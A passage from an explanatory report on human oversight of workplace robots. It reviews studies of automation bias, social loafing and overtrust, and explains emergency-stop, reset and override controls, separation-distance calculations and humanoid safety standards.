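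The experiment also allows a rough estimate of how many defects would get past each arrangement.

| Who inspects | Defects that escape, out of 96 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 5 | 5.2% |
| Robot, then a person who is as attentive as when alone | 0.77 | 0.8% |
| Robot, then a person, as measured | 1.70 | 1.8% |
| Person alone | 15 to 19 | 15 to 20% |

The last row gives a range because lone inspectors missed about 15 percent of the five key defects but 20 percent of all defects over the session. On these figures, the loss of attention more than doubled the number of defects the pair missed. The pair still missed far fewer than a person alone, so a factory that removed the robot to keep its inspectors alert would ship many more faulty boards.

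The estimate assumes that people left all of the robot's correct marks in place, and that the five defects the robot missed were about as hard to find as the rest. A more doubtful assumption is that a real robot would miss defects in the same pattern, with five misses close together after 72 correct marks. Inspectors might stay more alert if a robot missed a defect every few minutes from the start, and less alert if it missed one every month.

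The gap between the groups is less certain than Cymek and colleagues' p-value of 0.029 suggests. That value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the robot made no difference. Their other figures imply that they tested only for worse performance with the robot. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Cymek and colleagues call for a larger replication.

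Social loafing may also not have caused the gap. People in the robot group had a partner, but they had also just seen that partner get 72 defects right in a row, which is a well-known cause of complacency. The red marks may also have drawn their attention away from the rest of the board. To separate these explanations, researchers would need another group that believed it had a robot partner but could not see its marks.

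### Following a robot that has just failed

An inspector can spend 11 seconds on a board and then recheck it, but people in an emergency have less time to doubt a robot's instructions. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and four colleagues describe what 26 people did when a robot pointed the way out of a building during a staged fire.

*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes an experiment with 26 volunteers, mostly college students, who did not know the purpose of the research. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led them to a conference room. For half of them, it guided badly on the way, for instance by entering the wrong room and circling twice. While they sat reading, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door,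 the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

All 26 followed the robot. The researchers had expected the half who had seen it fail to ignore it.

The researchers then tried other failures on only 16 more of the project's 42 volunteers. They told some that the robot had broken down. In another test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in.

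This looks like automation bias, because the volunteers followed the robot despite having better information (a marked exit they had just used), but there were plausible reasons to follow it in the main test. A robot that a building's owner has labelled as an emergency guide might well have information about where the fire is, and the back exit was a real one. Some volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not send them into danger. Although all 26 volunteers followed the robot, other people might not. If 11 percent of such people would refuse, a group of 26 would still contain no refusers about one time in 20.

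A related experiment in a virtual maze had nearly the opposite result. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited more than 200 people online to find their way out of an office-like maze under time pressure. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot either led them straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, took a roundabout route that lasted 90 seconds, or stopped in a corner with no exit. Self-reported trust fell by 53 percent after poor guidance, and most people who said they no longer trusted the robot chose to go without it.

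The researchers had discarded four other kinds of failure after a pilot study because they took too long or people could not tell the robot was failing. Some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. When another robot kept driving into a wall, they did not realise anything was wrong. The 53 percent drop therefore applies to failures that people recognise. A worker who does not notice that a mobile robot is misreading labels has no reason to trust it less.

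People may have forgiven the robot in the smoke but not in the maze because they had less time to think, or because a physical machine was standing in front of them. The researchers guessed that the robot became an authority figure under pressure, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios (2022)*, from the same line of research, acknowledges that many factors remain unexplored and that physical evacuation experiments are very hard to run. Neither experiment tested employees in a building they knew well, who would have much more knowledge to check a robot's directions against.

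### When a robot contradicts a person's memory

A robot's error at work is often a plausible statement that conflicts with what somebody remembers. For example, a tablet may show bay 12 when the worker is fairly sure it was bay 21. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) tested a similar conflict in *Who Should I Believe?*. They showed 176 people a video of a healthcare robot in a home. The robot said that it was 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembered the time as 5 p.m. Participants then put themselves in the user's place and chose what to do.

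More people chose the robot's time (113) than the alternative (53), and ten gave other answers. Many chose the robot's time even though they suspected it was wrong. They included 16 of the 35 people who thought a fault in the robot was the most likely explanation, and 12 of the 35 who thought somebody else had changed its settings.

In half of the videos, when the user objected, the robot explained itself by citing records that showed someone had changed the schedule from an iPad. The explanation changed whom people blamed. The share who blamed the user's memory fell from 50 to 22 percent, and the share who thought someone else had changed the information rose from 5 to 35 percent. But the explanation had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. Leaving out the other answers, 63 percent followed the robot when it gave an explanation and 73 percent when it did not. A larger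 study might confirm that difference, but most people followed the robot in both cases.

An explanation can help people find the cause of an error without stopping them from acting on it. This suggests that a workplace screen showing the reason for a robot's choice should also offer a quick way to get the choice checked. The worker in the aisle can radio the control room, and a nurse can look at the prescription. Wang and colleagues' questionnaire had no specific option for checking, so people had to choose between the robot and a fictional person's memory. They had no way to know which was correct, so the 113 people who chose 4 p.m. were not necessarily making a mistake. People handling real pills might also have been more careful.

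### More automation, slower recovery

How tasks are divided between people and a robot affects how well people cope when the robot fails. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites laboratory research in which people who no longer controlled a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. Researchers have since asked whether the problem gets worse as automation takes over more of the job.

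A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it took over later stages of a task, such as deciding and acting, or did more within a stage. The analysis used a rank correlation, which would be +1 if more automation always went with better performance and −1 if it always went with worse. The correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. People call this pattern the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

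The trade-off was greatest where automation moved from analysing a situation to choosing the action. Fleet-management software would cross that line if it picked the bay itself instead of only highlighting a suspicious order. An employer worried about recovering from failures therefore has a reason to keep people involved in some decisions, even if the software could make them all.

The meta-analysis is weaker evidence for the usual explanation of how this happens, which is that people lose situation awareness when they stop making choices. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found less of it with more automation, four found no effect and two found more. The analysis also ranked results by whether they were statistically significant, so it does not show how much performance an employer would lose.

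*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test in which 204 students directed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether each pair was in danger and acted. For the other half, the software resolved dangerous pairs itself by sending one aircraft higher. In both groups, the software failed to deal with six of the 30 dangerous pairs, and the student had to step in.

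Students with the more automated system took about 12 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but they resolved about as many. The result partly supports the lumberjack effect. A delay of that length would matter little if a robot had misplaced a pallet, but a vehicle moving towards a person at one metre per second would cover about 12 metres in that time.

Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how much they trusted the software, how tired they were and how hard they were working. Students were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their trust was above their own average on a ten-point scale. They were 1.75 times less likely to do so for each extra point of workload and 1.40 times less likely for each extra point of fatigue. An earlier experiment by the same group had linked higher trust to slower responses, but the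 new one did not reproduce that result. High trust is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. High workload seems a better one, although its effect did not appear in the earlier experiment.

### Distrust and needless intervention

People also intervene when a robot is doing nothing wrong. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, students using the less automated system intervened more often between aircraft that were not going to conflict. The software may have encouraged this because it highlighted near misses as well as real conflicts.

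*Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied robot errors outside the laboratory, using a robot arm with a capsule coffee machine that stood in a university hallway for about three weeks without an experimenter beside it. Forty-nine people used it and experienced 43 errors, such as a missing cup or capsule. People visibly reacted to all but one of the errors. They smiled, talked, leaned in for a better look and, in 44 percent of cases, physically helped the robot.

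These customers did much better than the circuit-board inspectors, but they had a simpler job. They were waiting for their own coffee, they knew how it is made, and a missing cup is easier to see than a cracked capacitor. They still took an average of almost 19 seconds to start reacting after the error became visible. The times varied widely, so a few very slow reactions probably raised that average.

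A few people caused new errors by trying to help the robot, which could not recognise that a person had done a step for it. Others mistook correct actions for errors, such as when the robot took two cups at a time so that a full cup would not be too hot to hold, or gripped cups tightly to avoid dropping them. In a factory, a worker who misunderstood a robot in this way might stop it when it was working properly, or put a hand near it when it was about to move.

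Attention also faded as people got used to the robot. Of the seven people who came back for more coffee, five stopped filming it, and three walked away or turned to something else while it worked. This sample is too small to generalise from, but the change took days at most, and factory workers spend years beside the same machine.

A careful worker will make many needless objections when a robot's errors are rare. Suppose a worker notices 90 percent of a robot's misplaced pallets and wrongly objects to 2 percent of the correct ones. If the robot misplaces one pallet in 500, it will misplace 20 out of 10,000. The worker will catch 18 of these but wrongly object to about 200 correct pallets, so only one objection in 12 will be right. If the robot starts to misplace one pallet in 50, nearly half of the same worker's objections will be right. A supervisor who judges workers by the proportion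 of their objections that are justified will therefore think worse of them when the robot is working well, although the workers' judgement is the same.

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and their sessions lasted minutes or a few hours. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Experienced workers know what a good weld or a stable stack looks like, and they may care more about the consequences. But they have also seen the robot succeed thousands of times, which a laboratory session cannot reproduce. Cymek and colleagues suspect that social loafing is stronger in real workplaces, because people in a laboratory assume that somebody is analysing their behaviour. The experiments show that ordinary people can miss or accept a robot's errors in several ways, but an employer cannot use them to work out how often its own staff would do so.

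### Trust that varies with the task

Researchers describe trust as calibrated when it matches what a system can actually do. That match has to hold for each kind of task, not just on average. Suppose a robot stacks 99 percent of boxes correctly but only 80 percent of soft sacks, and four loads in five are boxes, so it succeeds about 95 percent of the time overall. A worker who expects 95 percent success with both will check too many boxes and too few sacks. A screen label that reads "95 percent reliable" would encourage this mistake.

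To calibrate their trust, workers therefore need cues that distinguish risky cases from safe ones. They can learn some of these cues from experience, including failures they encounter in training. The robot can provide others if its software can estimate when it is likely to be wrong.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied how people respond to a robot that reports its own failures. They asked 54 people to solve six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed on three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or carried on as if it were holding a piece it had failed to grasp. After each failure, the robot behaved in one of three ways:

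- It gave no sign that anything was wrong.
- It announced that something might have gone wrong, apologised, and asked the person to make any fixes needed.
- It named the mistake and apologised. If it had misplaced or failed to grasp a piece, it also corrected this.

After a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the failure. A vague admission raised trust about as much as a precise one. After a freeze, acknowledging the failure made no reliable difference to trust, perhaps because many people took the pause for normal processing time.

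Silence also left people unsure of their own role. One participant felt "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". Another said of a misplaced piece that "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". This participant had noticed the error but begun to doubt their own judgement instead of the robot's, which could easily lead to automation bias.

However, Tabatabaei and colleagues measured trust, and employers should not always want more of it. They did not measure whether the announcements helped people catch more errors. The announcements were also always true, because the researchers had scripted the failures. Real software will miss some of its own failures and raise some false alarms.

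Software that flags a robot's likely failures can save workers a great deal of effort, but it also gives them a new reason to stop checking everything else. Suppose a robot fails 40 times in 1,000 operations, the rate implied by the 96 percent success in the Mercedes-Benz trial, and its software flags 80 percent of the failures and 5 percent of the successes. A worker can then check 80 flagged operations, 32 of which are real failures, instead of all 1,000. But the other eight failures carry no flag, and all eight get through if the worker comes to treat unflagged operations as safe.

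An employer could counter this by having the worker check a random sample of unflagged operations. Checking one in 20 would add 46 checks and find a failure about a third of the time. This is a poor way to catch individual errors, but over several weeks it would show whether the flags had become less accurate.

### Judging before seeing the robot's verdict

Another remedy is to have the worker inspect the board or choose the bay before seeing what the robot decided. The worker then has to do the search without relying on the robot's answer, and reaches a judgement before a wrong answer can influence it.

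A second inspector helps most when they check the work independently. Two independent inspectors who each find 70 percent of defects together miss only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). The gain is much smaller if the second inspector just glances at what the first has marked.

The evidence comes from pairs of people rather than people with robots. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants searched images for rare targets, in a simulation of breast-cancer screening. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other.

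In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. Neither member of the pair showed signs of loafing, and together they found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspector could see the marks. The second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than the first inspectors, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still outperformed people working alone.

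Hiding the marks therefore maintained people's effort, but the experiments do not show that visible marks made detection worse. Other studies that Cymek reviews are less favourable to visible marks. In a simulated chemical plant, second inspectors who could see a highly reliable partner's ratings checked much less. In a document-checking study, people who followed a highly reliable reviewer spent less time and missed more errors, but those who followed an unreliable one did not. The risk seems greatest when the partner is nearly always right, as employers hope the robots they buy will be.

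In the circuit-board experiment, inspectors who worked alone, without the robot's marks, found almost one more of the five key defects than those who worked with the robot. They also believed that nobody else was checking their boards, so it is impossible to tell how much of their advantage came from the missing marks. Hiding the marks might therefore give an employer all of that benefit or only part of it.

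Hiding the robot's verdict creates extra work, because the worker has to inspect everything, including the boards on which the robot has already found the defect, and someone has to settle every disagreement. On the circuit boards, the extra inspection time would have been small, because people took about as long with the marks as without them. Where the verdict does save time, an employer could hide it for only the most serious cases. For example, the dispatcher who approves ten hazardous pallets a shift could choose a bay for each one before the fleet manager's choice appears on the screen. If the two choices differ, the dispatcher looks again before the robot moves.

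Airports use another method, which doesn't change the order of checks. Cymek describes how baggage scanners insert fake images of threats among the real bags, so that screeners see dangerous items more often than passengers bring them. A factory could do the same by adding circuit boards with known defects and a hidden identification mark. The share of these boards that inspectors catch would show how well they are paying attention, which their time per board does not. The factory would have to remove every one of these boards before shipping.

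These methods suit decisions that can wait a few seconds. A person beside a moving arm cannot decide independently and then compare that decision with the robot's, because the arm will already have moved. The robot can still signal its next movement in advance, but the worker then needs a control that takes effect before the movement is complete.

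## How stop, override and reverse controls work

A worker who notices a robot's mistake in time still needs a control that can correct it. An ordinary robot cell has several such controls. Some stop the robot, some let a person move it, and some allow it to start again. They leave the robot in different states, and confusing those states can be dangerous, for example if a worker reaches into a robot that has stopped moving but still has power.

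Technical standards define most of these controls. The main one for industrial robot arms is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 (ISO's *Robotics*, 2025) covers the robot itself, and Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the whole installation, including the gripper and surrounding machinery. The European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Part 1 relies on the 2015 edition of ISO 13850 for emergency stops and doesn't cover the hazards of robots that drive around. Driverless trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, whose 2023 edition gives autonomous mobile robots as an example of such trucks, according to Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety*.

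### Stopping the robot

A stopped robot may or may not have power in its motors. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once. Brakes then halt the arm, which may leave its planned path as it slows.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the robot to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
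- Category 2 also brings the robot to a controlled stop but leaves the power on, so that the motors hold it in position.

The category numbers do not rank stops by safety. A category 0 stop works even if the motor control has failed, but it may jolt the load. After a category 2 stop, the robot can resume quickly, but anyone beside it depends on electronics to keep it still.

| Control | What the person does | What the machine does | State afterwards |
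|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | Presses "stop", for example at the end of a shift | Halts in a controlled way and keeps hold of its load | At rest, ready for an ordinary start |
| Protective stop | Opens a gate or walks through a light curtain, perhaps by accident | Halts the movements that the sensor guards against | At rest, with or without motor power |
| Emergency stop | Presses the red button | Halts every hazardous function in the button's area | Motor power off, button locked in |
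| Enabling device | Holds a switch in its middle position | Allows movement, and makes a protective stop if the person lets go or squeezes hard | At rest until the person uses the switch again |
| Reset | Presses "reset" after checking the area | Clears the stop but does not move | At rest, ready to start |
| Restart | Presses "start" | Begins to move | Running |

The normal stop is a recent addition to ISO 10218. IBF Solutions explains that it should bring the robot to rest without unintentionally releasing the load, and that it is also meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If the emergency stop is the only one within reach, people will use it for routine pauses such as lunch breaks. This wears the brakes needlessly, and colleagues no longer take a pressed button as a sign that something is wrong.

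A sensor, such as a laser scanner, a pressure-sensitive mat or a switch on a gate, triggers a protective stop, so the stop does not depend on anyone noticing the danger. Installations can use a category 2 protective stop when a worker comes close to load a part, with a safety function that monitors for unwanted movement during the stop. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 counted this monitored stop as one of four ways for people and robots to collaborate. Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, report that the 2025 edition treats it as only a safety function. The other three remain: guiding the robot by hand, adjusting its speed to a person's distance, and limiting its force on contact.

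Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, be available at all times and take priority over every other function. After an emergency stop, a raised part can still fall and compressed air stays in the hoses, so a technician who has to work inside must also isolate the energy sources and lock them off.

ISO grades the reliability of safety functions from "a" (lowest) to "e". According to IBF Solutions, the defaults in Part 2 are "c" for an emergency stop and "d" for a protective stop. The emergency stop probably has the lower default because designers treat it as a backup for when other measures have failed, whereas people depend on a protective stop every time they open a gate.

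Manufacturers can exceed these defaults. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, part of a cobot manual, rates the emergency stop at "e", with a probability of dangerous failure of 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one in 35 million hours. For the protective stop, the probability is 3.92 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 2.6 million hours. These figures cover only the equipment and leave out the chance that nobody presses the button, which is likely to be far greater.

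Workers also need to know how much of the plant a button stops. A red button on a palletising cell might halt the arm and its conveyor but not the driverless truck that collects the pallets. Engineers use the term "span of control" for the part of a plant that a control affects. DIN, the German standards body, has published a contents list for Part 2 that includes a separate clause on the span of emergency stops. Workers can't tell a button's span by looking at it, so a label or a coloured line on the floor helps.

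### Controls for working close to a robot

Technicians sometimes have to stand beside a robot while it moves, for example to teach it a new position. They hold a portable control panel, called a teach pendant, with a three-position switch on the back called an enabling device. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position. It stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder.

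The switch has a third position because some people let go when frightened and others clench their fist. With a two-position switch, clenching would keep the robot moving. After a hard squeeze, the technician must release the switch fully before enabling movement again. Otherwise the robot could start up as the hand relaxed through the middle position.

An enabling device only permits movement, so the technician must also press a key to move the arm. ISO 10218 also requires a reduced-speed function that limits the arm to at most 250 millimetres per second, about a sixth of walking pace. The enabling device mainly protects the person who holds it. A second technician in the cell, whom the first may not be able to see, needs a separate device.

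A mode selector determines which controls work. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, lists three modes for industrial robots: manual (for teaching), automatic and remote. ISO 10218 calls for a selector that people can lock in each position, such as a key switch, or for another way to restrict access, such as a code. Each position must allow only one mode. A technician who selects manual mode and takes the key into the cell can be fairly confident that nobody will put the robot back into automatic mode.

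Local control addresses the related danger of someone elsewhere sending the robot a command. While a technician controls the robot from the pendant, the control system must refuse commands to move from any other source, such as a control room or a fleet manager. ISO calls this a single point of control. But every emergency stop in the area must still work, including one that a colleague outside the fence presses. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, lists local and remote control among the new sections of Part 2.

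### Reset and restart

After an emergency stop, a worker has to find and clear the fault, check that nobody is in danger, release the button, reset the system and restart the robot. Neither releasing the button nor resetting the system may start the robot. Keeping these steps separate gives the worker several chances to notice that a colleague is still in the robot's work area.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, covers where to place safeguards. It classes reset and start buttons as controls whose use can immediately increase the risk. Their position therefore matters. Suppose a worker walks into the palletising cell to pick up a fallen box, and a colleague sees the open gate and closes it. If closing the gate restarted the arm, the worker would still be inside. If the reset button is outside the fence, with a clear view of the whole cell, the colleague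 has to go there to reset the cell and has a good chance of seeing the worker first.

A robot cell has what ISO calls whole body access when a person can be completely inside the safeguarded space. Designers must then take extra steps to prevent an unexpected restart. Unless other sensors detect people inside, designers must also work out whether someone in the cell could reach the reset button over, through, around or under the safeguard. Someone who pressed the button this way could start the robot while still standing next to it.

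Many mobile robots restart automatically after a protective stop, once the path is clear. A warehouse would be hard to run if someone had to reset a vehicle every time a person walked past it. But a worker who steps in front of such a vehicle to stop it has only paused it. To keep it still while checking the load, the worker has to use a stop that needs a manual restart.

### Freeing a trapped person

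Stopping a robot can leave someone trapped. If a robot arm is pressing a worker's hand against a table when the power goes off, the brakes may hold the arm in place. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218 for this reason distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps the body part so that it can't.

Both parts of ISO 10218 include clauses on moving a robot without drive power. On many arms, a rescuer can release the brake on one joint at a time and then push the arm by hand. A strong push can move some small arms even with the brakes on. Moving the arm by hand is usually safer than restarting the motors, because the arm might continue its program and press harder on the trapped person.

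The rescuer has to know which way each joint will move when its brake opens. Opening the brake on a raised joint lets everything beyond it drop, so someone must first support the full weight of that part of the arm and its load, or it may fall on the person underneath. Many grippers stay closed when power fails so that they don't drop their load, so a finger caught in the gripper may need a different release from a hand caught under the arm.

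In an emergency, nobody has time to work out from a manual how to release a robot's brakes. A site could post short instructions on the robot cell showing which brake to release and how many people it takes, and keep any tool needed nearby. The night shift needs enough people to follow the instructions.

### Cancelling a task or returning a load

A robot's decision is easier to reverse early. Before a mobile robot picks up a pallet of solvent, the dispatcher can simply cancel the order. Once the pallet is on the forks, cancelling leaves the loaded robot without a destination, so the dispatcher must give it a new one. After delivery, the original task no longer exists, so somebody has to create another to bring the pallet back.

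The order of steps also matters. If a dispatcher cancels the job before correcting the stock record, the fleet manager may generate the job again a few seconds later. It is safer to hold the vehicle, correct the record, cancel the old job, assign the new one and then release the vehicle. The software should show when it has accepted each change, because a dispatcher who presses "cancel" during a network fault may believe the job is gone while the vehicle is still following it.

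Returning a load is a new task with its own risks. The rack it came from may now be full, and people may be standing in the aisle the vehicle used. A robot arm also cannot always run its program backwards. To pick up a box it has placed, it must close the gripper before lifting, and another box may already be on top.

A person can remove a badly placed screw, but cannot undo a drilled hole, a mixture of two chemicals or a dose of medicine that a patient has swallowed. When an action cannot be undone and an error would have serious consequences, a stop button is a poor substitute for approval in advance, such as the dispatcher's approval of hazardous pallets.

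### How far a robot moves before it stops

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a colleague at 1 metre per second. A worker takes 2 seconds to see the danger, decide what to do and reach the emergency stop, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The arm travels 2 metres before the worker presses the button and up to 0.3 metres afterwards, so it will probably hit the colleague if they were less than 2.3 metres away at the start.

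Changing the assumptions shows which of these times matter most. In the table, we assume that a technician holding an enabling device reacts in 0.5 seconds and that a sensor responds in 0.1 seconds. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop in every case. The distances are upper limits because they don't account for the robot slowing down as it stops.

| What triggers the stop | Total time | Travel at 1 m/s | Travel at 0.25 m/s |
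|---|---|---|---|
| A worker who has to reach a button | 2.3 s | 2.3 m | 0.58 m |
| A technician with an enabling device in hand | 0.8 s | 0.8 m | 0.2 m |
| An automatic sensor | 0.4 s | 0.4 m | 0.1 m |

Better brakes would do little for the worker at the button, because the worker's response takes 2 of the 2.3 seconds. Slowing the robot to a quarter of its speed helps much more, and so does removing the need to reach for the button. An emergency stop is still worth having because it can prevent a second impact, keep a crushing injury from getting worse and halt a robot whose mistake develops slowly. For example, a worker has plenty of time to stop a vehicle that will reach the wrong bay in 20 seconds.

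Designers use a similar calculation to decide how far a sensor must be from the danger. ISO defines the separation distance as the minimum distance that prevents a person from reaching the hazard before it has ceased. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current formula:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance in millimetres. K is the speed at which the person approaches, which is 2,000 millimetres per second for an arm or hand and 1,600 for walking. T is the overall response time, from the moment the sensor detects someone until the danger has ended. D_DS is how far a body part can get past the sensor before triggering it. Z is any extra distance the application needs, for example to allow for brake wear.

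Take a light curtain across the opening of the palletising cell. Its response time and the robot's stopping time add up to 0.4 seconds. Suppose that a hand can get 130 millimetres through the curtain before the sensor reacts, and that the designer adds 50 millimetres for wear. With the faster speed, the formula gives

S = (2,000 × 0.4) + 130 + 50 = 980 mm.

Because the result is above 500 millimetres, the standard allows the designer to recalculate with walking speed, as long as the answer does not fall below 500:

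S = (1,600 × 0.4) + 130 + 50 = 820 mm.

The light curtain must therefore be at least 82 centimetres from the nearest point of danger. If the plant later fits a heavier gripper and the robot takes 0.1 seconds longer to stop, the minimum distance rises by 16 centimetres. A curtain set at 82 centimetres will then be too close, even though it still works and its light is still green. Someone has to measure the stopping time again after such a change.

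ISO leaves running, jumping and falling out of the calculation. A person running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 0.4 seconds and would reach the arm in this example while it was still moving. The 2024 edition adds a method for calculating a "dynamic" separation distance for mobile machines, where the danger itself moves, and for cases where nobody knows which direction a person will come from.

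Some robots stop when they detect contact. Hamrikova and colleagues describe tests in which the German Aerospace Center used a lightweight arm to drive sharp tools into animal tissue and artificial skin. The tools went in deeply without collision detection, but when force and speed limits were switched on, the forces were much lower and the researchers saw no injuries. They still concluded that such robots are safe only with limited speed and energy and with tools that have no sharp edges. These robots stop only after they make contact, so a person must be able to withstand the first blow.

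### Changing the task or disabling a safeguard

"Override" can mean changing a robot's task or disabling one of its safety functions. If a worker redirects a pallet from bay 12 to bay 21, the robot still slows down for people on the way. But if a worker switches off the robot's laser scanner so that it can squeeze through a narrow aisle, the robot may no longer stop for anyone.

An employer can reasonably let many workers change a robot's task, since a mistake usually means a pallet ends up in the wrong place. Only a few trained people should be able to disable a safety function, and only for a particular job and a limited time, with another protection in its place. For example, a technician teaching the robot works inside the fence, protected instead by the robot's reduced speed and an enabling device.

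ISO's category of controls that can immediately increase risk helps with borderline cases. Pressing "stop" seldom increases the risk, so anyone may do it. Driving a vehicle by hand overrides only its task, but it puts a heavy machine in motion under human control, so the driver needs training. Changing the vehicle's destination to a bay beside the heaters creates no danger from movement but could start a fire. Employers therefore have to consider the result of each override as well as the type of control.

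Giving more people the power to override does not always make a workplace safer. Suppose that each person who can switch off the scanner does so wrongly in one shift out of 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so during a shift is about 0.2 percent with two people and about 3 percent with 30. Giving the same 30 people a stop button makes the workplace safer, because any of them might notice a danger and stop the robot.

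Workers or managers sometimes disable or bypass a safeguard because it interrupts the work too often. The employer should find out why it keeps triggering, and perhaps move a walkway or slow the robot, instead of only forbidding the practice. San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano note in *You Can Go Your Own Way, but Keep Me Informed* that workers may keep away from a robot just to avoid triggering the function that slows it down, which is a milder form of this problem.

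One experiment made the worker responsible for keeping a distance from the robot. Eight people each brought paper documents to a table three times for a robot to inspect, while a mixed-reality display showed where the robot was and where it was going next. The robot did not slow down as they approached, and stopped only when a collision seemed imminent. Six people never came close enough to make it stop. The other two came that close once each, for 0.4 and 1.1 seconds.

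Participants said they felt safe, though two found the information excessive. San Martin and colleagues see the results as encouraging but preliminary. The automatic stop remained in place and activated in two of the 24 trials. The pilot therefore supports giving workers better information and more freedom to choose where they stand, but not removing the stop that protects them when they misjudge the distance.

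### Humanoids that fall when the power is cut

Cutting the power makes most fixed arms safer, but it can make a two-legged robot fall, because the robot needs power to keep its balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever made someone stop the robot. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that, on average, current humanoids are 163 centimetres tall and weigh 66 kilograms, and that nearly all have hard outer shells. It warns that such a machine could trap anything beneath it.

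If a robot 1.63 metres tall toppled like a stiff, uniform pole, its head would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63), or about 7 metres per second. A real humanoid would probably fold at the knees and land more slowly, but its head could still hit a worker standing 1.5 metres away, beyond the reach of its arms.

One alternative is for the robot to stop walking but keep balancing, much like a category 2 stop. This prevents a fall only if the balance control works. Another is for the robot to crouch or sit down before its power is cut, as in a category 1 stop. If crouching takes 2 seconds, a person at walking speed covers 3.2 metres before the robot is safe, so a sensor would have to detect them at more than that distance, compared with 82 centimetres for the palletising arm. An employer can also keep people out of the area where the robot could fall, although this gives up some of the advantage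 of a robot built for human workplaces.

The right stop also depends on what is happening. If a humanoid is pressing someone against a wall, leaving the power on keeps up the pressure, but cutting it could make the robot fall on them. A bystander cannot be expected to choose between two stop buttons in a second or two, so the manufacturer has to build the choice into the robot and tell people what the robot will do. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained at a trade fair that the industry lacked even "that easy big red button".

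Existing standards also do not fully cover humanoids. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a notice from the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, ISO 3691-4 excludes self-balancing machines, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in industry. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics* entry for it describes robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have legs or balance on wheels. By 2026 the standard had reached the committee draft stage. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by a company in the working group, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication in about mid-2028. A separate second part will cover installing these robots in a workplace.

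China is moving faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half strolling pace. They also require a humanoid to update its record of its own posture at least 200 times a second and to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. At the recommended top speed, it would move one centimetre in that time. Most of the other figures in the article concern performance, such as a 90 percent success rate in picking up rigid objects with one arm. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan for many more standards by 2028, including some on safety governance.

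Until a common standard exists, an employer cannot assume that humanoid robots from different makers will respond the same way when someone presses the emergency stop button. One might freeze upright while another collapses. Before working near a humanoid, workers need to know how it will respond and how far away to stand.

### When the worker cannot see the plan

When a learned model controls a robot, workers cannot look up its next movement in a program. They may therefore recognise a mistake only once the arm is moving, when there is little time to stop it.

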